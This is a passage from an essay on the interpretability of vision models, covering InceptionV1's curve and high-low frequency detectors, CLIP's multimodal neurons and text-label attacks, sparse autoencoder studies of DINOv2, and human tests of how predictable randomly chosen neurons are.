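| shallow arch | half rising and half level, level, half falling and half level | 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| straight level line | level, level, level | 0 + 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| straight rising line | rising, rising, rising | 1 + 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
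| bowl | falling, level, rising | −1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 |

Like the real neurons, the toy detector responds less to a flatter curve and only weakly to a suitably angled straight line. Without the two negative weights, the bowl would score 0.5, and the detector would fire weakly for a curve facing the wrong way. The curve detectors in mixed3a similarly have a second, weaker range of response, called an echo, 180 degrees from the preferred one. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

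In InceptionV1, the main inputs to the mixed3b curve detectors are line detectors and smaller, simpler curve detectors. When Olah and colleagues plotted the five-by-five grid of weights between an early curve detector and a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights formed the shape of the curve. A small curve anywhere along that path excites the mixed3b detector, while an early detector for the opposite orientation inhibits it.

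These grids simplify the network slightly, because Olah and colleagues obtained them by multiplying two successive sets of weights and leaving out the ReLU in between. They also don't understand the role of many smaller weights, though they saw no sign of a second pattern that would make the neurons fire for something else.

The ten circuits are approximately rotated copies of one another, so they don't need ten separate explanations. In the toy example, turning the arch detector upside down swaps its left and right weights but leaves the slopes unchanged, because a line looks the same after half a turn. The resulting detector scores 2.5 for the bowl and 0 for the arch. If ten early detectors feed ten full ones, there are 100 grids of weights, but each depends mainly on the angle between the orientations its two neurons detect, so only about ten are distinct. One estimate is that this symmetry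 simplifies the whole circuit about fiftyfold. Text has no obvious equivalent to rotating a picture, so vision models may be easier to interpret in this respect.

The neurons that use the curve detectors provide another check. The next layer combines the detectors into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, with weights in the places one would expect for curves. If the detectors responded to clocks instead, one would expect the next layer to use them to recognize clocks. One neuron in that layer at first looked like another curve detector with some odd secondary responses, but turned out to detect the round tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers acknowledge that whether to call such a neuron a curve detector or a cup detector is a matter of judgement.

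### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The most demanding test was to write the circuit from scratch. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network whose weights one of the researchers set by hand, using what the team had learned about the algorithm and without copying the trained values. Edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and small curves, which feed the final curve detectors. The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, too many to set individually, but because of the symmetry, a few patterns generate most of them.

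The hand-written network covers every stage from edges to curves, but it lacks the trained neurons' tolerance of different colours and textures. Cammarata and colleagues showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and found that the hand-written neurons approximately matched the trained ones. They didn't report the match as a percentage, and a test on drawings doesn't measure how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-written neurons in place. Researchers have since listed how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover, and whether they can handle colour, as an open problem.

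Even so, this is a stricter test than labelling neurons, because a vague or mistaken account of the circuit would probably not produce working weights. The curve work also analysed individual weights, which the GPT-2 study of repeated names did not.

The work also took months, though the researchers had expected to understand the ten neurons in about a week. They point out that they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the time on details. Still, at that rate nobody could study all of InceptionV1's neurons as thoroughly.

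### The missing curve detectors

The gaps between the ten detectors suggested that studying individual neurons had missed some curve features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. Each autoencoder learned two to eight times as many features as there were neurons in the activations it covered, using ten positions from every training image.

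Some of the features in mixed3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no neuron did. The network already represented these orientations with combinations of neurons, as we would expect from superposition.

The double curve neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, looked like another case of superposition. One of them separated mainly into three features: a curve at one angle, a curve at the other, and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an artifact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty grew, the double curve feature weakened and the two single curve features strengthened, which fits that suspicion.

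Gorton also decomposed a neuron that the original researchers could not categorize, and found features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents these results as examples, without measuring how many features in each layer are interpretable.

The number of new curve detectors may also be misleading. Orientation varies continuously, so the possible angles form a circle, which a sparse autoencoder can only cover with separate directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that, on an artificial circle, an autoencoder can slightly reduce its loss by tiling the circle with more and more features. Finding 20 curve features would therefore not show that the network distinguishes 20 kinds of curve, since a larger autoencoder might have found 40.

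*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) avoids the problem by letting a feature occupy a small block of directions. One block in InceptionV1 was active for curves at every angle and recovered the whole circle of orientations, which individual neurons and ordinary autoencoder features split into parts.

The block also helped to explain why the responses of some curve neurons, oddly, repeat every 180 degrees. One can record an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which repeats after 360 degrees, or as (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which repeats after 180. For an arch at 90 degrees and a bowl at 270, the first pair gives opposite values, (0, 1) and (0, −1), while the second gives (−1, 0) for both. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that the network contains both kinds of pair and that these neurons read the second kind.

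So the original account of the curve detectors was right about what the neurons respond to, but incomplete about how the network represents orientation. The network represents it as a continuous quantity, which the ten neurons sample at ten angles. This is still easy to understand, and arguably simpler than a list of ten detectors with gaps between their angles.

### Detecting a change from fine to coarse detail

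Curve detectors are a weak test in one way, because people have a word for curves, would expect a vision system to detect them, and had already found curve-detecting cells in animals. High-low frequency detectors are less obvious. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image, so fabric or gravel has a high frequency, and a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen detectors in mixed3a that respond when one side of their field of view has a high frequency and the other has a low one.

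The researchers tested high-low frequency detectors the same way as curve detectors. Images optimized to activate the neurons always had fine patterns on one side and smooth ones on the other, even when the optimization rewarded variety. The photographs that most activated the neurons often showed a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. A change in frequency was enough to activate the neurons even where no object had an edge, so they don't simply detect the edges of objects.

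The researchers confirmed this with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full 360 degrees.

The weights suggest that the network built its high-low frequency detectors by arranging unoriented detectors in different positions, rather than by combining earlier neurons that already had an orientation. The strongest inputs to every high-low frequency detector come from the same two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures.

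To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. With two patterns, one was a mixture of high-frequency neurons and the other a mixture of low-frequency neurons. Each pattern responded to its own range of frequencies at nearly any angle. A detector's orientation therefore comes from the positions of its positive and negative weights.

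For instance, a simplified detector could have a weight of +1 for fine texture on the left, −1 for coarse texture on the left, and the reverse on the right. Feathers (fine) on the left and blurred leaves (coarse) on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 = 0, and blurred leaves on both sides give −1 + 1 = 0. Leaves on the left and feathers on the right give −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A mirror-image detector would respond to that last picture.

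At least one input fits this pattern less well. The network weights it mostly as if it were another detector of fine texture, even though it comes from a neuron that already compares textures on two sides. One would expect the network to use that neuron's orientation.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries. They generally ignore which side has the finer detail. A detector for vertical boundaries receives positive weights from both mirror-image versions of the high-low frequency detector, as well as from edge and colour-contrast detectors, because all of these are evidence that one object ends and another begins. Negative weights are useful when a shape requires a continuous region, since a change in frequency across that region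 is evidence against the shape.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives neuron 376 in mixed3b as an example of an object boundary detector. Gorton later found that the neuron responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, and that a sparse autoencoder separated it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. The original description was roughly correct but left out the second feature.

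Similar families of detectors also appear in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at nearly the same relative depth, 29 to 33% of the way through. There are likely examples too in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet.

### Understanding a feature without a name for it

Olah and colleagues weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors, were confused by them at first, and called them "simple and elegant" only in retrospect. No caption or label contained the concept, and they had to make up a name for it. They could still say what the neurons respond to, test that description on new images, find the weights responsible, and explain how the next layer uses the result. The feature is therefore a mild case of the "frobnoloids", the useful but unnamed categories that worried the commenter under Joseph's post.

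InceptionV1 is therefore tractable by the same standard as language models, because people can describe some of its features and trace how it computes them. By that standard, the strong form of the language claim is false, and so is the more general idea behind it, that a network's features are understandable only if language has already picked them out.

One could reply that high-low frequency detectors were easy to describe once someone had seen them. Vision scientists already talked about spatial frequency, and photographers call the quality of a blurred background "bokeh". On this view, language already had the concept, though not in a single word.

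But this reply changes Joseph's claim, which was that language has already organized what the model learns from. Here, only the people studying the model used language. Anyone who explains a feature, whether from text or pictures, needs words or some other shared notation, so the researchers' success can't show that text is special. The only part of the reply that still holds is that vision models take more effort to interpret. In a language model, researchers can start from a concept they know and search for it, whereas these researchers had to examine neurons until they noticed a pattern.

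Human choices might also have entered through the photographs. Photographers usually focus on the subject and let the background blur, so ImageNet pictures already partly separate objects from their surroundings. A network trained on them could have learned features that reflect this habit rather than something vision needs more generally.

Research on mice makes this less likely. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to create 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. When the mice saw these images, the neurons responded on average about 75% as strongly as they did to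 the single best image, while the network had predicted at least 85%.

For many neurons, the images had two parts, one with a fixed pattern and one that could contain any piece of a particular texture. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred higher frequencies in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. The researchers also edited pictures of birds, replacing the bird and the background with different stripes. About 99% of the neurons responded most to a picture that included a boundary, and for 39% the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency.

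Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors. The parallel is inexact because they define the mouse cells mainly by how one part of the receptive field tolerates shifts in the texture, a separate property from the difference in frequency. The experiment with stripes also used the predictive network rather than live mice. But the mice's visual systems didn't develop by learning from captioned or labelled photographs, so a similar feature can evidently arise without such training.

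A better objection to relying on these detectors is that the researchers could only publish explanations for the neurons they understood. They reported that mixed3b also contains many neurons without a simple description, including some that seem partway to detecting animal parts but still respond to many other things. The two families show that people can understand features of images without help from the training text, but we can't infer from them what share of a vision model is this understandable, especially beyond its early layers.

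## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and the part played by captions

The curve and high-low frequency detectors are a few layers from the pixels. The best-known results from the layers just before the output come from CLIP, which has neurons for particular people, countries and moods. These concepts are much more abstract than curves, but the neurons are harder to use as evidence against the claim that language models are uniquely interpretable, because CLIP learned from captions.

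### How captions train an image encoder

Training computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every picture and every caption in a batch, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It multiplies the similarities by a scale factor, then uses softmax to turn each picture's scores into probabilities over the captions, and each caption's scores into probabilities over the pictures. The loss is low if the correct matches have high probabilities in both directions.

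Suppose a batch contains a street party in Rio, a beer festival in Munich and a bowl of lemons. Early in training, the image encoder detects crowds but can't tell the two parties apart. With invented similarities and a scale factor of 10:

| Picture | "Carnival in Rio" | "Oktoberfest in Munich" | "Lemons in a bowl" | Probability of own caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, early | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
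| Munich, early | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| lemons, early | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 99.5% |
| Rio, later | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 98% |
| Munich, later | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 98% |
| lemons, later | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 99.5% |

The average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability in the last column) falls from 0.47 to 0.02. Detecting a crowd rules out the lemons, but to tell Rio from Munich the image encoder has to detect some other visible difference, such as flags, buildings, clothes or the writing on a banner. InceptionV1's training didn't reward telling countries apart, because none of ImageNet's categories is a country.

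### Neurons for people, places and moods

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the image encoders of four CLIP models, mainly a convolutional one called RN50-x4. They focused on the last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations and the pictures that activated it most. They also drew English words as images and recorded which words activated the neuron most, so the text reached the network only as pixels.

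Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". The researchers compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported neurons like CLIP's in human patients, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

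Feature visualization works poorly on such neurons because the optimized image tends either to mix photographs, drawings and lettering into nonsense or to show only one of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize a theme, such as faces or text, from the activations in earlier layers. They used it to steer the optimization towards that theme, which produced a separate image for each theme the neuron responds to.

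They also tested a few neurons across their whole range of activation, as they had with the curve detectors. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images and sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues compare this to a topic in a body of text, with the person as its strongest example.

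Emotion neurons behave similarly. One responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and another responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even mostly hidden ones. Region neurons respond to a place's name, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to that place on an unlabeled world map. About 4% of the neurons in the layer are regional by a fairly strict definition, and perhaps 8% by a looser one.

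These examples could be the few neurons that happened to make sense, so the researchers also checked a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64 to 88%) and 18% polysemantic but with recognizable parts, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. This is strong evidence that interpretable neurons are common in the late layers of at least one image model. But it rests on the researchers' own judgement after a fairly quick look, a much lower standard than the months of tests behind the curve detectors.

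Some of what CLIP represents doesn't show up in single neurons. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary the company published alongside the study, reports that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. The researchers never found a San Francisco neuron, or an obvious combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city".

### From neurons to classes and emotions

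Goh and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet using CLIP's neurons, with most of the weights forced to zero, to see how the neurons could combine to produce a decision. With an average of three neurons per class, the classifier's top five predictions included the right answer 56.4% of the time. That is poor for a classifier but surprisingly good for one small enough for a person to read all its weights. A bird neuron counts in favour of bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a dog neuron in favour of various breeds. The neurons roughly follow the hierarchy from which ImageNet took its categories, although nobody gave CLIP that hierarchy.

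CLIP has words for many more emotions than it has emotion neurons. The researchers took sentences such as "I feel jealous" and used the weights that connect the two encoders to find which image neurons each sentence depends on. Jealousy corresponded to a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and boredom to relaxed plus grumpy. They edited these lists by hand, which may make the combinations look neater than they are. But they also gave the encoder a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the matching word rose.

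This traces the computation from the last layer to the output. It does not explain how the earlier layers combine edges and textures into a Spider-Man neuron, which is probably a much larger problem, so CLIP has no equivalent of the hand-written curve circuit.

### When a written label overrides the object

If one neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on a picture of something else might change the model's answer. A finance neuron in CLIP, for instance, responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". The researchers wrote short texts on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in the same eight places on each, and counted how often the answer changed to the target class.

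| Text added | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text altered only 7 to 8% of the pixels. In another example, the classifier's top guess for a photograph of a chihuahua was the correct breed, at 17.5%. When "pizza" was written on the photograph eight times, the top guess became pizza, at 83.7%. Handwriting in real scenes can cause the same kind of error as computer-drawn text.

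The researchers found the text "shark" by trying short class names one after another, but they found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words. The descriptions of those neurons therefore predicted errors on new pictures, which a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to do. The lower success rates show that one neuron rarely determines the answer alone.

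### Two readings of the same neurons

Goh and colleagues attribute the multimodal neurons to the captions. A network that processes text learns features for topics such as countries and moods. When training aligns that network with an image encoder, either the text side must lose those features or the image side must develop visual counterparts. They call the second outcome "inverse grounding" because language gives a vision model more abstract features, whereas others hope to use pictures to ground language models in the world.

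Two details support this. One polysemantic neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first four letters. An experimental version of CLIP, trained to write captions instead of matching them to pictures, also had features that seemed similar, so the captions probably matter more than how the model is trained on them. On this reading, CLIP is Joseph's best example, since connecting a vision model to language gave it concepts that people recognize.

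In support of the opposite reading, the image encoder receives only pixels, and researchers understood its neurons with much the same tools they had used on InceptionV1. A language model has far more contact with language, since its input and output are both text. Yet Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with a single meaning were particularly rare in large language models, while most of the neurons Goh and colleagues sampled seemed to have one. If contact with language made neurons readable, we would expect the reverse, though nobody judged the two kinds of model by a common standard.

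The concepts may also reflect the world as much as language. GPT-J is a language model trained only on text, but *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) describes a neuron in it that detects horses in pictures once a small trained adapter connects the model to an image encoder.

Both readings can be partly right, because captions could affect which concepts a model learns without affecting whether people can understand them. A model trained without captions might lack a feature for Brazil but still have a clear one for sand. The language claim holds only if the features of image-only models are hard to understand. Researchers can check this, but a missing Brazil feature would not be enough to show it.

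### What image models learn without captions

CLIP is usually compared with DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without captions or category labels. It was trained to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture and to predict the content of hidden patches.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on the second-to-last layer of a CLIP vision transformer and of DINOv2, using ImageNet pictures for both. One CLIP feature responded to Rio's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, they found a feature that responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.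 Another CLIP feature responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, while DINOv2 split the same pictures among features for visual details such as crumpled metal.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision gives a model knowledge of the world that purely visual training can't provide. Their evidence is too weak to show that visual training can't provide it. They inspected examples by hand and didn't count how many features of each kind the two models had. A sparse autoencoder can also miss a feature that the model has. And CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images, so the captions weren't the only difference between them.

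The same paper contains good evidence that DINOv2's features are readable. The researchers trained a simple classifier to label each patch of a picture from DINOv2's activations, and then suppressed one feature that seemed to represent sand. To change only that feature, they:

1. computed the feature strengths and kept a record of whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct;
2. lowered the strength of the sand feature;
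3. rebuilt the activation, added the unreconstructed part back, and ran the rest of the model.

Suppressing DINOv2's sand feature made the classifier label the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water" but left its labels for the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. Suppressing features for beds, cars or paintings had similarly specific effects. People supplied the classifier's labels, but DINOv2 had learned to represent sand without them. These are selected examples, as the CLIP ones are, but they show that researchers can describe features in an image-only model and confirm the descriptions by intervening.

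*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) compares models more systematically, by training one autoencoder on three of them at once. The three are a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's categories, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a list of 6,144 features. Each training step encodes one model's activations and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. A feature therefore helps most if it represents something that all three models represent.

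The researchers then measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the models. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of a feature's activity that come from each model, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln p_i$$

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, ln 2 / ln 3 (about 0.63) if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored at the top of the scale, a second group scored around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2. The shared features included colours, thin wiry objects, bolts and dog faces. The features that contributed most to the reconstructions also tended to fire in all three models on the same patches.

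The method favours shared features by design, so these numbers overstate how similar the models are. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each model, only 23 to 38% of the universal features had a close match. Still, DINOv2's features for bolts and dog faces can't come from captions.

Only a few features were specific to one model. Some of SigLIP's responded to both pictures of a thing and its written name, as CLIP's neurons do. DINOv2's concerned space and geometry, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, and the top faces of boxes. People understand all of these easily, but captions rarely mention them.

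*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a larger study of DINOv2, supports the same conclusion. It describes 32,000 features, including detectors for object boundaries and for three distinct kinds of depth cue that match principles from visual neuroscience. It also describes "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere in a picture except on a particular object, and which a classifier can use as a kind of negation. Captions don't name everything in a photograph except one object, yet the pattern takes only one sentence to explain once someone has pointed it out. The study also finds that sparse, independent directions don't fully describe how DINOv2 organizes its features, so the list of features is an incomplete account of the model.

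### Written words without captions

Until recently, only captions seemed able to teach a vision model to respond in the same way to a thing and its written name. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested this on fourteen vision models, including several versions of DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. They wrote each of 1,481 words and names on 96 photographs that contained no other text. For every photograph they also made a control, replacing the letters with a patch of scrambled texture. To get one direction per word, they subtracted the model's output for the control from its output for the word, averaged the differences over the photographs, and then subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary.

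In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of countries had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,560 candidates. This compares with 55% in a CLIP model, 0 to 2% in the DINOv2 models, and 0.6% by chance. Brand names from the same industry and nouns of the same kind were also close together. The models did much worse on synonyms. The best DINOv3 model scored 10% and CLIP scored 20%, compared with roughly 70% for models that read the words as text.

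The researchers also compared the direction for a written word with the average direction for ImageNet pictures of the thing it names. In one of the large DINOv3 models, the right class was the closest match out of 1,000 for more than half of the 200 words tested. The match was almost as close when they left out every picture in which they had detected text, so labels in the test photographs can't be the whole explanation.

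So an image model can connect "tiger" with pictures of tigers without training on captions. But its training pictures can still contain language. DINOv3's came mainly from public Instagram posts, which often have writing in them, and Gjølbye and colleagues don't know whether the model learned the associations from the scenes around the words or from other words in the same picture. Someone who thinks that language is the source of readable concepts could argue that the model was still exposed to language through this writing.

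That reply doesn't work for DINOv2. In these tests its directions for words showed no more sign of meaning than those of an untrained network, and Gjølbye and colleagues cite earlier work in which words written over a picture didn't change its predictions. Written language can't plausibly explain DINOv2's features for sand, perspective and depth, so they are better evidence against the language claim than anything in DINOv3 or CLIP.

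The best candidates for concepts that appear only with captions are those that group pictures by what people know about them rather than by how they look, such as the country features and the accident feature that covers both photographs and cartoons. Researchers have found these in CLIP and not in DINOv2, but neither Stevens and colleagues nor Gjølbye and colleagues looked for them in DINOv3. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same pictures, one with captions and one without. Gjølbye and colleagues cite one such comparison, by Liu and colleagues in 2025, which found that captions strengthened the representation of text and of fine-grained object categories. This finding doesn't establish that these concepts need captions to exist.

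### Labelling features through CLIP

Captions have one other advantage for interpretability. Because CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, researchers can ask which words best match a part of the image encoder. Goh and colleagues simplify the last step of CLIP, ignoring where in the picture things are, to

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

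Here x_img contains the activations of the last layer's neurons, x_text is the vector for a text, and W is a matrix of weights connecting the two. Multiplying W by the vector for "I feel jealous" gives a weight for each neuron, which is how the researchers found the combinations of emotions.

One can also choose a neuron and look for the text that scores highest on it. Suppose the neuron's row of W is (0.9, 0.1), the vector for "a shocked face" is (1, 0), and that for "a sleeping cat" is (0, 1). The first text scores 0.9 and the second 0.1, so "a shocked face" is the better label. Goh and colleagues searched texts automatically and found phrases about shocked eyes for the shock neuron and smiles for the happiness neuron, though they picked their published examples from a larger set.

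This gives CLIP something like the vocabulary that makes the logit lens possible, which Joseph said vision lacked. It shares the logit lens's weakness of always producing a reading, and it applies directly only near the output, where the image and text encoders map into the same embedding space.

CLIP can also label neurons in other image models. CLIP-Dissect runs the same pictures through CLIP and the other model. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a fixed list matches each picture, then labels the neuron with the word whose scores most resemble the neuron's activations across the pictures. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) criticizes such methods because a fixed list limits what they can express. It proposes having a generative model write the descriptions instead, and reports that these were more accurate on randomly selected neurons.

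A longer list of words helps only if CLIP can match the words to the right pictures, which it learned to do from captions. "Hummingbird" or "microphone" would fit some of the pictures that most strongly activate a high-low frequency detector, but the accurate description is "a change from fine to coarse texture," and people almost never write that under a photograph. CLIP has had little opportunity to learn which pictures such a phrase describes, so it may give the right label a low score even when the label is on the list.

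A label that fits a neuron's strongest responses can also fail to describe most of the others. The CLIP neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana" fires most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols. But when Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures from across its activation range, they found that its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly followed the ethnicity of the people shown. Anyone who relied on the best-matching word would have missed what the neuron usually responds to, which is a possible source of bias.

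Labels from CLIP could therefore distort the comparison between models trained with and without captions. If researchers scored features by how well CLIP's words fit them, a DINOv2 feature that detects the tilt of a scene would score low, even though a person could recognize the feature from a few pictures.

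## Whether the early vision successes were special cases

Someone who thinks language models are unusually easy to interpret can accept all the findings from InceptionV1 and CLIP and still argue that these models were special cases. The researchers may have published only the neurons that were easiest to interpret. InceptionV1 may have been easy because it is a small convolutional network, and other image models may be much harder. Or people may be so good at looking at pictures that they see a meaning in almost any neuron.

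These objections can't save the claim that language models are uniquely interpretable, but they matter for the weaker claim that language models are easier to interpret on average, because a few unrepresentative successes would be weak evidence about image models in general.

### How much of InceptionV1 was explained

In 2020, the Circuits researchers estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. If that means 80% of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, they understood about 850 there. They would then have understood about 2,150 of the nearly 9,000 neurons in later layers, or about one in four.

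The best-known examples did come from the part of the network that was easiest to understand, and the researchers were open about this. *Curve Detectors* says that not every neuron is meaningful, and it gives practical reasons for starting with curves. Curves are a modest step from the edge filters most people already accepted, and artificial ones are easy to draw. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of understanding a single vision model.

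Language models have the same problem. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations (less than 2%) captured more than half of the variance. We can't compare this directly with 3,000 out of 10,000, because the vision researchers were judging their own understanding, while GPT-4's explanations had to pass a numerical test. But anyone who discounts the curve detectors as hand-picked should also discount the best-known neurons in language models.

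### Testing people on randomly chosen neurons

A better check on selection is to pick neurons at random and see whether people can predict what activates them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this for InceptionV1. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs or images optimized by feature visualization. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

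Ten people took the test on 45 neurons. They scored 92% with photographs, 82% with optimized images and close to 50% with no reference pictures. In a second experiment with the same setup, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with optimized images on 80 other neurons. Feature visualization, the method that produced the optimized images and many of the Circuits thread's illustrations, therefore helped people less than photographs did.

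The researchers had chosen 36 of the first 45 neurons at random. They had picked the other nine, mostly from the catalogue published with *Feature Visualization*, because those neurons looked interpretable. People did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine neurons are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and with an average of 92%, scores on the hand-picked neurons could not have been much higher. Still, if the published examples had been rare exceptions, people should have found the random neurons much harder.

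The test is easy to pass, though, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range. A polysemantic neuron can also do well. If its reference pictures show both cats and cars, for example, people will correctly choose a new picture of a car. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons have a single meaning.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, covering a square of one where this reduced the activation most and a square of the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more. The 18 neurons tested came from nine layers and two branches of the network. Of the 323 people who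 took part online, 250 passed the quality checks. Four groups of 50 each saw a different kind of reference picture, and the remaining 50 people saw none.

People scored 67% with either photographs or optimized images, and 60% with no reference pictures. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, reached only 73% with photographs and 69% with optimized images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%. So the reference pictures raised people's scores by about seven points. For most neurons, performance was close to or just above chance.

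A square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the part of the picture that matters, which limits how well anyone could do. But the result shows that people learn little about a typical neuron from a quick look at nine pictures. Researchers who spent months on the curve detectors made far more precise predictions, but neither experiment shows how many other neurons could be predicted that well with as much work. Participants also didn't look at any weights, so the concern about selection remains strongest for circuits.

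### Larger and newer image models

InceptionV1 has 6.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared it with eight other image models, using the same choice between two photographs. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million parameters. The training sets ranged from about a million pictures to 400 million, and the models included two vision transformers and two trained like CLIP. Thirty people judged each of 84 randomly chosen neurons per model, and more than 1,900 people took part in total.

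With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every model, and most of the differences between models were not significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data made models easier to interpret. No model was easier than InceptionV1, and the newer architectures were harder. A network thirteen times its size was only a little harder. On this evidence, InceptionV1 was a favourable choice, but its neurons were not much easier to interpret than those of other models.

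The 80% accuracy was also sensitive to the choice of images. For two of the models, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the photographs that produced the most extreme activations with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations. With optimized images as references, it fell almost to chance. People could recognize what a neuron responded to most strongly but had a poor idea of its behaviour otherwise. Similarly, the strongest activations of CLIP's Ghana neuron were misleading about its more common ones.

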